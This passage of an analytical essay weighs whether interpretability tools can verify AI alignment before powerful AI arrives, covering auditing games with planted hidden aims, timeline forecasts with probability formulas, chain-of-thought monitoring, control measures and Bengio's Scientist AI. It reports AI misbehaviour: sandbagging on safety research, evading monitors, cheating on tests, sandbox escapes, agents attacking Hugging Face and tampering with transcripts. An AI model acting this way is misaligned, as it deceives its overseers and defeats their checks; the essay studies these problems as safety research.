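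| July 2025 | AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% alone, 42% pooled |
| May 2026 | Newer AI agent without training data, using earlier interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| May 2026 | The same agent with natural language autoencoders | 12–15% |

This is the nearest thing to a series of scores on one task, but it can't be read as a trend. The similarity between the 13% of 2025 and the 12–15% of 2026 doesn't show that the field stood still, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different AI model as the auditor, gave it different software and changed the grading. They warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones. The 2025 agents also had an easier task, because they could search the training data. The SAEs of 2025 helped only when researchers had trained them on text that included the invented documents, so they may have worked largely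 as a search engine for incriminating passages.

The comparison within the 2026 study is much more informative because the auditor and the target stayed the same. One new tool raised the success rate at least fourfold. This is progress on a problem that matters for verification, since a hidden aim that developed by accident may have no telltale documents behind it.

It is also far from a usable check, because an auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers applied the tool at a layer of the network where earlier work had located a feature for the model's hidden motive. When they applied it at a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer. The tool mainly helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours it had already found,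 and did little to uncover more of them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier game, in which a person working with an AI agent examined five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic without trying to hide it. The pair identified all three and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. From three catches out of three, we can be 95% confident only that the miss rate for such models is below 63%, by the same calculation as for the table of miss rates above.

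### How much looking inside adds

A good investigator can learn a lot about a model just by talking to it, so winning an auditing game doesn't show that interpretability helped. To find out what a tool adds, researchers have to run the same investigation with and without it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

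With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its faults. The next two best tools were also black-box. SAEs added little, and steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

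These averages combine very different results for different target models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When the models had received the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is a bad sign for verification, since a model with a real hidden aim could be no more likely to reveal it than these models were to confess.

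Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than the tool. One model had learned to cheat on coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, and the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. On another model, the SAE's features pointed the agent towards AI regulation, and the agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two black-box tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model. Better agents should get more out of the same tools, so part of the gap may close without any progress in interpretability.

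Black-box methods may also have an unfair advantage in these games, because some test models reveal more than others. In experiments with models that had a planted bias about race, gender or age, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded far more often on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). A game made up mostly of such models will therefore make interpretability look unnecessary. In contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

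Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. For example, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy based on whether logging was off and how closely anyone was watching. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a confident false explanation, and gave the remaining third no training in explaining themselves. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

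The paper proves that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting the model's next decision by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information that the tool's output carries about that decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from past decisions and the model's own account. The model's explanations matter because if they are already full and truthful, I is zero and looking inside the model cannot improve accuracy.

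The experimental results were consistent with this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the best tools, which measure how much each part of the input affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly reflected which facts the model had read rather than which it had used. An automated search over 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

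Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with such a simple case are unlikely to solve the real one. That seems fair for the tools they tried, but those did not include natural language autoencoders, which came out a month later. The models also had only two billion parameters, and predicting yes-or-no decisions is a different task from recognising an aim.

All of these studies used planted behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly described the auditing games cited in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, as "not clearly representative".

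### Keeping up with the frontier

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit avoids some of these problems, because the model was about to be released and nobody had planted its awareness of being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%, which behavioural tests alone would not have revealed. The audit is probably the best public example of interpretability changing the outcome of a real safety check.

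Unlike the result of an auditing game, this measurement can't be checked against a known answer. The true rate could be above or below 8%, and Google DeepMind says a core difficulty of such work is telling real test awareness from side effects of the intervention.

Anthropic used the same kind of intervention on Claude Opus 4.6 and also measured the model's awareness of being tested with natural language autoencoders. On three of nine alignment tests, stronger suppression steadily reduced the signs of awareness, and on the other six there was little to suppress. Across a wider set of 16 evaluations, the tool found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because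 it sampled only 50 words or word pieces from each long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the tool to compare tests, not to measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Between the two audits, researchers made clear progress by gaining a way to see part of what they were suppressing, but they can't derive a miss rate from it.

The Sonnet audit was possible only because the model was good enough at recognising tests to cause the problem. Most of the other results in this section come from models well behind the frontier of 2026: GPT-2 XL, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Progress on these models can overstate progress on frontier models, which work through longer tasks, use more tools and, as Lindsey observes of Claude Mythos 5.2, solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Natural language autoencoders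 cannot practically cover a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens, and real audits often involve longer ones.

Progress measured on a fixed model can be much larger than progress measured on the newest models. Suppose a check misses 60% of planted flaws in the newest model of 2026. After a year of work, it misses only 40% in that model, but 55% in the newest model of 2027, which is larger and better at concealment. The miss rate on the old model has fallen by 20 percentage points. The miss rate on the model the developer is about to release is only 5 points lower than the rate on the previous year's model a year earlier, and if the frontier had moved a little faster, there would have been no improvement.

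Win rates can also rise because auditors improve, without any progress in interpretability. An AI auditor built on a 2027 model will probably win more auditing games than one built on a 2025 model, even with the same tools. Comparing the same auditor's results with and without a tool is a better guide to what the tool contributes, but a developer deciding whether to trust a model also needs to know the overall miss rate.

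Marks proposed something similar in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He wants researchers to judge their tools by how much they improve an AI auditor's performance on a standard set of test models, much as engineers judge a network design by how well it predicts text. He acknowledges that the set would have to change as AI changes, and at the time he counted only one high-quality open-ended auditing game.

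Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that great science comes from new ways of seeing a problem, which no existing score can measure in advance. Marks replied that a real insight should let people solve something they couldn't solve before, and cited the atomic bomb as evidence that the physicists of 1945 had understood something. Ngo may be right about how breakthroughs happen, but a developer with a deadline still needs some test to judge whether the breakthrough has arrived.

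Marks also suggested a way to include natural flaws. Once a model has been in public use for a while, people know about some of its faults, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on tasks. Researchers could give the model to an auditor that doesn't know about these faults and count how many it finds. A developer could also file its auditors' findings before each release, with and without interpretability tools, and score them a year later against what users had discovered. This would miss any flaw that never surfaced, but it would produce a new data point with every frontier model.

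## How much time is left

Amodei warned in April 2025 that interpretability can improve every year and still come too late. During 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for very capable AI much earlier.

### The race and the 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capability, and gives rough dates for both. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. On the trajectory of early 2025, he would have bet strongly on getting there within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If those early dates are right, the checkup would arrive about three years or more after such systems.

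Amodei suggested several ways to narrow the gap. More researchers could work on interpretability, and governments could require companies to disclose how they use it to test models. Export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and they could use part of that lead to let interpretability mature. He also argued that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find problems. This argument applies more to monitoring and investigation than to verification.

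In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This wording is imprecise. A check that misses 40% of misaligned models still detects most of them, but in the earlier example almost one in ten of the models that passed such a check was misaligned. If "model problems" includes everyday faults such as flattery, which are far more common than hidden aims, a tool could find most problems without finding any hidden aims. And "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

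On any reading, Anthropic has at most about a year left, and its recent statements don't suggest that it is close to its goal. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that in September 2026 Amodei listed interpretability among four areas where companies should use the time gained by slowing down, and it describes current methods as limited. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is concentrating on safety work that can be useful within 18 months, or by the middle of 2028.

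Missing the 2027 target would not show that the field has stalled, since Amodei set it as a goal, not as a forecast. Anyone making plans should probably rely on his estimate of 5 to 10 years instead.

### What the forecasts date

Many of the short timelines forecast in late 2026 draw on a report published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check these estimates. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors.

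*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Extrapolating from several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates adds less support than it seems to, because the methods rely heavily on the same evidence about one company.

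The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Patel now argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at, where many results that people had missed can be found through persistence. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and gave dates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

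Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) gives a fuller distribution than most. Paul Christiano gave his estimate in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
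| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
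| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Noahpinion also summarises the case made by sceptics such as Ramez Naam, who argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that returns to AI research diminish, and that progress had shown no sign of speeding up. METR's estimate is strong evidence against the last claim. The question of diminishing returns is still unresolved. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before, so the acceleration could fade as money and computing power run short.

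The forecasts have been unstable. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the same group's previous model had. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said his own date was now "around 2030", as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Less than a year later the group was back to 2027, with Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moving there from about 2030 after the METR report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi objects that forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, and still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A developer that bases its plan on the latest median could have to rewrite it twice a year.

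Verification could be needed well before AI can do every office job, for example if a system is good enough at hacking, so none of these events is the deadline for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's worry in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A developer that plans to hand its research to AI may also need verification by the time it does so, because a misaligned AI researcher could pass its aims on to the systems it builds.

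Christiano's figures come closest to estimating the date of need. He puts the overall risk of losing control of AI within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. People can only lose control to a system capable of taking it, so the chance that the date of need falls within the year must be at least as high. Without a slowdown, his one-in-three chance of superintelligence raises that minimum to about a third. According to Mother Jones, however, most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

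### The chance of being ready in time

A simple model turns these dates into a chance of success. Suppose that a method will be ready in L years, and that the date of need has a median of m years from now. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, which means that if the date hasn't yet come, the chance that it comes in the next year is always the same. The chance that it still hasn't come then falls by half every m years, so the method is ready in time with probability

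P = 2^(−L/m).

If the median is four years, for example, the date of need has a 16% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already arrived. A method that takes three years has a 2^(−3/4), or about 59%, chance of being ready in time.

| Median date of need | Ready in 2 years | Ready in 3 years | Ready in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 35% | 18% |
| 4 years | 71% | 59% | 42% |
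| 14 years | 91% | 86% | 78% |

The medians of 4 and 14 years correspond roughly to Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040, if the date of need coincides with the events they forecast. A median of two years is close to Christiano's view, since his one-in-three chance within the first year implies a median of 1.7 years if the hazard is constant. Two years is, if anything, a little later than the AI Futures Project expects.

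The same formula applies to Amodei's bet. His 5 to 10 years leave about 3.3 to 8.3 years from December 2026. With a median of four years, interpretability would have a 56% chance of being ready in time at the early end of that range and a 24% chance at the late end. With a median of two years, the chances would be 31% and 6%.

These figures assume the method will work after L years. If a developer thinks interpretability has a 30% chance of supporting verification within three years, and the median time left is four years, the chance of having verification in time is 0.3 × 59%, or about 18%.

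A developer that can't choose between the three medians should average the chances of success in the table's rows, which gives a three-year method a 60% chance. Averaging the medians instead gives 6.7 years and a 73% chance. That is too high because the long median raises the average a lot but can't raise the chance of success above 100%.

The hazard may also rise over time, since AI that speeds up AI research makes each year more dangerous than the last. If it grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the formula becomes P = 2^(−(L/m)²). A method ready at the median still has a 50% chance, but earlier methods have a better chance than under a constant hazard, and later ones have a worse chance. With a median of four years, the chance for a method that takes three years rises from 59% to 68%, while the chance for one that takes five years falls from 42% to 34%.

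Delays near the median also matter more under a rising hazard. If a three-year method slips by a year, its chance of being in time drops by 18 percentage points, compared with 9 under a constant hazard. The higher figure for methods that are on schedule is therefore little reassurance unless the developer has good reason to believe the schedule.

Some forecasts imply the opposite pattern. If Astral Codex Ten's dates refer to the ends of years, the hazard is about 17% a year until the end of 2027 and about 6% a year after that. This makes sense if nobody knows how far AI can speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten calls this one of the biggest unknowns in its forecast, and says the process could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". In that case, the next year or so is unusually dangerous, and a developer that gets through it can expect to have more time left than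 before.

### If AI does the research

AI could also make interpretability research faster. Cammarata has already used AI tools to study neurons at a scale that people would have taken much longer to reach. Amodei based his estimate of 5 to 10 years on the trajectory of early 2025. But the same AI also speeds up capabilities research.

If AI makes interpretability research a times faster and brings the date of need b times closer, the formula becomes

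P = 2^(−(L/m) × (b/a)).

Only the ratio of b to a matters. If interpretability and capabilities research both go twice as fast, a three-year method with a four-year median still has a 59% chance of finishing in time. If only interpretability goes twice as fast, the chance rises to 77%, and if only capabilities research does, it falls to 35%. Forecasts such as those by Lifland and colleagues already allow for AI speeding up capabilities research, so a developer that uses their dates should adjust only L, or it will count the same acceleration twice.

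It isn't clear whether faster research helps capabilities or interpretability more, but my best guess is capabilities. METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns well-specified tasks, where success can be checked automatically. Some interpretability work fits that description, such as predicting when a neuron will respond or running the same experiment on thousands of features. Deciding whether an explanation captures what a model is doing is much harder to score, because nobody has the right answers. Faster research also doesn't shorten the wait for users to discover a released model's natural flaws. Interpretability could still gain more if most of its remaining work turns out to be large-scale labelling.

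Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

AI may also do worse work on safety than on capabilities. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did this without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop went along with ethical doubts by the model, which some of the tasks, such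 as teaching models to evade monitors, might reasonably raise. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

As a very crude estimate, if AI did all the research on both sides and this gap carried over to its research speed, capabilities would gain 1.6 times as much as interpretability, and the 59% chance would fall to 44%. The true effect could be much smaller, because completing items in a coding test differs from making progress in research, and interpretability work may not affect a model the way evading monitors does.

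The secrecy is probably a bigger problem than the lost speed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a developer could believe that its AI researchers were two years from a working check when they were four years away. The finished check could also have gaps that the AI researchers knew about and didn't mention. Before relying on interpretability tools built by AI, people would have to test them on planted flaws that the AI had never seen.

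### Buying time

Developers can also try to delay the date by which they need verification. In 2025 Amodei doubted that they would slow down against market pressure, though he thought it just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He expected that evidence to come most likely from interpretability. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, however, his reasons included the speed of recent progress and an incident that was alarming even without evidence from interpretability, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

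In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

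Lifland gives modelled estimates of how long this measure and two waiting periods would delay dangerous capabilities. During a waiting period, a company can't use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
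|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The model's median estimate is that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities in general by only 2 to 3 days, since other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

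If a measure pushes every possible date of need back by d years, a method that takes L years will be ready in time with probability 2^(−(L − d)/m), as long as d is less than L. If the method takes three years and the median m is two years, that probability is 35% with no delay. A delay of three days adds about a tenth of a percentage point, six weeks adds a little over one point, and five months raises the probability to 41%. Reaching 90% would require a delay of about 2.7 years.

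No company can gain that much time alone, because its rivals would overtake it and the date of need depends on whichever developer builds powerful AI first. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. Christiano adds that a developer that pauses while holding a dangerous model may have it stolen. So the delays companies have adopted so far hardly change the odds that a method needing three years will be ready in time, though they might shorten L by freeing staff for safety work.

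### Giving short timelines extra weight

There is a case for planning as if time were shorter than one believes, because the value of work depends on both how likely a scenario is and how much difference the work would make in it. If verification isn't needed until 2040, many more researchers with much better tools will have worked on the problem by then, and a contribution made in 2027 will probably matter little. The same contribution could matter a great deal if verification is needed in 2029. Someone who thinks 2029 is the less likely date might therefore still do best to prepare for it.

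This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the work can be finished in time. If the hazard is constant and the median is four years, there is a 16% chance that verification will be needed within one year, a 25% chance that it will be needed between one and three years from now, and a 59% chance that it will be needed later. Work that takes one year can help in the last two cases, while a method that takes three years can help only in the last. The argument therefore favours methods that can be ready quickly, and it supports ambitious interpretability less than its urgency might suggest.

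Very short timelines may also leave little chance to change the outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If that is right, the best use of effort then may be to gain time, and technical work is most useful if superintelligence arrives a few years later.

A scenario's importance should not change the estimate of its probability. A developer that raises its chance of a 2027 date because work matters more in that scenario, and then gives 2027 extra weight when it sets its budget, has counted the same consideration twice. thezvi rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. A developer could meet both conditions by preparing quick safeguards first and continuing slower work alongside them, provided it starts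 the quick ones early enough.

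## How early the alternatives have to be started

In late 2026, the alternatives to interpretability-based verification are at very different stages. Companies already monitor models' written reasoning, but this is getting less reliable. They also have parts of a control system in place. Nobody has yet built a non-agentic system that could compete with frontier models. How long a developer can wait before starting on any of these depends on how long the work takes and how sure the developer wants to be of finishing before the alternative is needed.

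### The latest start

Suppose again that the date of need has a median of m years from now and a constant hazard, so that a method ready in t years is in time with probability 2^(−t/m). A developer that waits w years, and then needs L years for the work, is ready in w + L years. If it wants a chance of at least p, it needs

2^(−(w + L)/m) ≥ p,

which rearranges to

w ≤ m × log₂(1/p) − L.

The first term on the right is the deadline for finishing the method. For p = 70%, log₂(1/p) is about 0.51, so the developer has to finish in roughly half the median, or about two years if the median is four. If the work takes two years, the developer can wait 5.2 years to start when m is 14, and about three weeks when m is 4. When m is 2, the developer should have started a year ago.

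A developer that wants more confidence has to start much sooner. To have a 90% chance with the same two-year method, even a developer that accepts Erdil's median of 2040 can wait only about seven weeks. A developer that gives equal weight to all three medians has a 70.4% chance if it starts today, and can wait about two weeks before that chance falls below 70%.

If the hazard rises in proportion to time, the limit becomes m × √(log₂(1/p)) − L. With a median of four years, this allows a delay of about ten months instead of three weeks. With a median of two years, it is still too late to start.

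A developer that keeps reapplying the formula may never start. Under a constant hazard, a developer with a 14-year median calculates today that it can wait 5.2 years. If nothing has happened five years later and the median is still 14 years away, the same calculation again allows 5.2 years. The developer should therefore fix the starting date once and move it only when it learns something about m or L.

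"Too late" here means only that the developer can no longer reach its target. If the median timeline is two years, a method that takes two years and is started today still has a 50% chance of being ready in time, which may be well worth having. Each further year of waiting removes 29% of the remaining chance, compared with 16% for a four-year median and 5% for a 14-year median.

### Monitoring written reasoning

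The basic version of this method needs no lead time because companies already use it. It only partly replaces verification, since a model with a clean record could still have harmful aims.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do only so much computation before producing each word, so they have to write out intermediate steps on hard tasks. Models also have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case in which the developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, then shows that monitors would detect any dangerous capability that depends on written reasoning.

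Chain-of-thought monitoring looked promising in 2025. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommended more work on it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, while conceding that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

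By September 2026 both halves of Schulz's argument had weakened. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls monitoring of written reasoning the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment training works, and reports that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI had tried to protect the method by never training on the reasoning, so that models had no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing anything out. This last change directly undermines the first half of Schulz's argument, and Lindsey also observed it in Claude Mythos 5.2.

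The second half depends on models being unable to hide what they write. Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for a model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

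These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and concludes that the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the method still works for harmful plans that a model can't devise without writing out its reasoning, though fewer plans will require this as models improve.

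There were signs of this at Anthropic too. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes a test in which researchers placed models partway through an attempt to compromise research. A late version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions were much more likely to contradict its written reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) in the later Mythos 5.2, but judged them not strong enough to overturn its safety argument.

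To keep the method useful, developers would need new training methods that put less pressure on the reasoning, and new measurements to detect when it stops being informative. Pachocki is hopeful but gives no date. Changes to training take effect only in a new model, and companies now release one every few months, so six to eighteen months seems a reasonable range if the fixes work. They may not work, and if models no longer need to write things down, developers might have to give up some capability to get readable reasoning back.

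Unlike most safety methods, this one could be ready today and useless by the date of need. Suppose it has a median of k years of useful life left, also with a constant hazard, and that its end is independent of the date of need. The chance that it still works when the developer needs it is then

k / (k + m).

If k is 2, this gives 50% for a two-year median, 33% for four years and 13% for 14 years. Monitoring written reasoning therefore looks more promising for people who expect danger soon. But the independence assumption makes it look better than it is, because the same progress that makes models dangerous early probably also makes them better at reasoning silently.

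### Control

Control makes verification less necessary, since it is meant to keep even a misaligned model safe. To build it, a company needs secure places for its models to work, monitors that run all the time, people to investigate alarms and a reliable way to stop the model.

Large parts of this already exist. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does within the company, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI has also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which Astra works with tools, which requires significant computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar measures, including sandboxes (sealed-off environments), review of code changes, and classifiers that block actions.

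Anthropic also grades its confidence in these measures. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervades the model. Verification is supposed to deal with this second case, and here Anthropic also relies on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones and an alignment assessment. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic drew on interpretability research, outside tests and reviews of internal transcripts, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So one of the most detailed public arguments for relying on control still depends partly on knowing something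 about the model's aims.

In recent tests, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This apparently rapid progress is in alignment, because the tests measure a model's tendency to break out and not how well a sandbox would hold a model that was trying to escape.

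Even the drop in willingness is hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a related result from Anthropic's behavioural audits. An AI investigator with interpretability tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

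Control has also failed outside the laboratory. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and according to Goodfire, they were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Pachocki notes that the agents respected one boundary, against manipulating people, but ignored the spirit of others. If containment fails against agents that are only trying to raise a score, it is not ready for a system working against its developers.

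How well control works on more capable models depends mostly on the monitors. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that a small, simple monitor is easier to trust but may have blind spots that a much smarter model can find, while a monitor as capable as the model it watches is usually a similar model and may share any hidden aims. Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to have Mythos monitor Mythos because it was the most capable monitor available. I expect control to remain useful for models somewhat more capable than those of late 2026, particularly for catching clumsy misbehaviour, but I doubt it could contain superintelligence by itself.

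One to three years seems plausible for building a control system that could support a serious safety argument for the next generation or two of models. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's overview gives no lead time. Companies can add individual monitors and restrictions within months, but they need longer to secure all the systems that models work on and to test the whole arrangement against a model that is trying to defeat it. Part of that work would have to be repeated for each new generation. OpenAI also says that safeguards which block bad actions limit what developers can learn about how a model would act without them.

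### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is a non-agentic design called Scientist AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero hopes to make verification unnecessary by training the system so that it never develops hidden aims.

Current models learn first to imitate human text and then to produce results that people or automated graders reward. Bengio argues that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding results can lead a model to pursue goals nobody chose. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but most statements would be labeled as something someone said, and a much smaller set, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, would be labeled as true. The system would look for the hypotheses that best explain all these data and answer questions with probabilities. If it read many claims that the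 Earth is flat, it could explain them with the hypothesis that some people hold a false belief.

The safety argument depends mainly on consequence invariance, the condition that training may reward the system for explaining data it already has, but never for what happens in the world because of its answers. Without this condition, even a pure predictor could be dangerous. For example, if it were rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions, it might manipulate people into making the world easier to predict.

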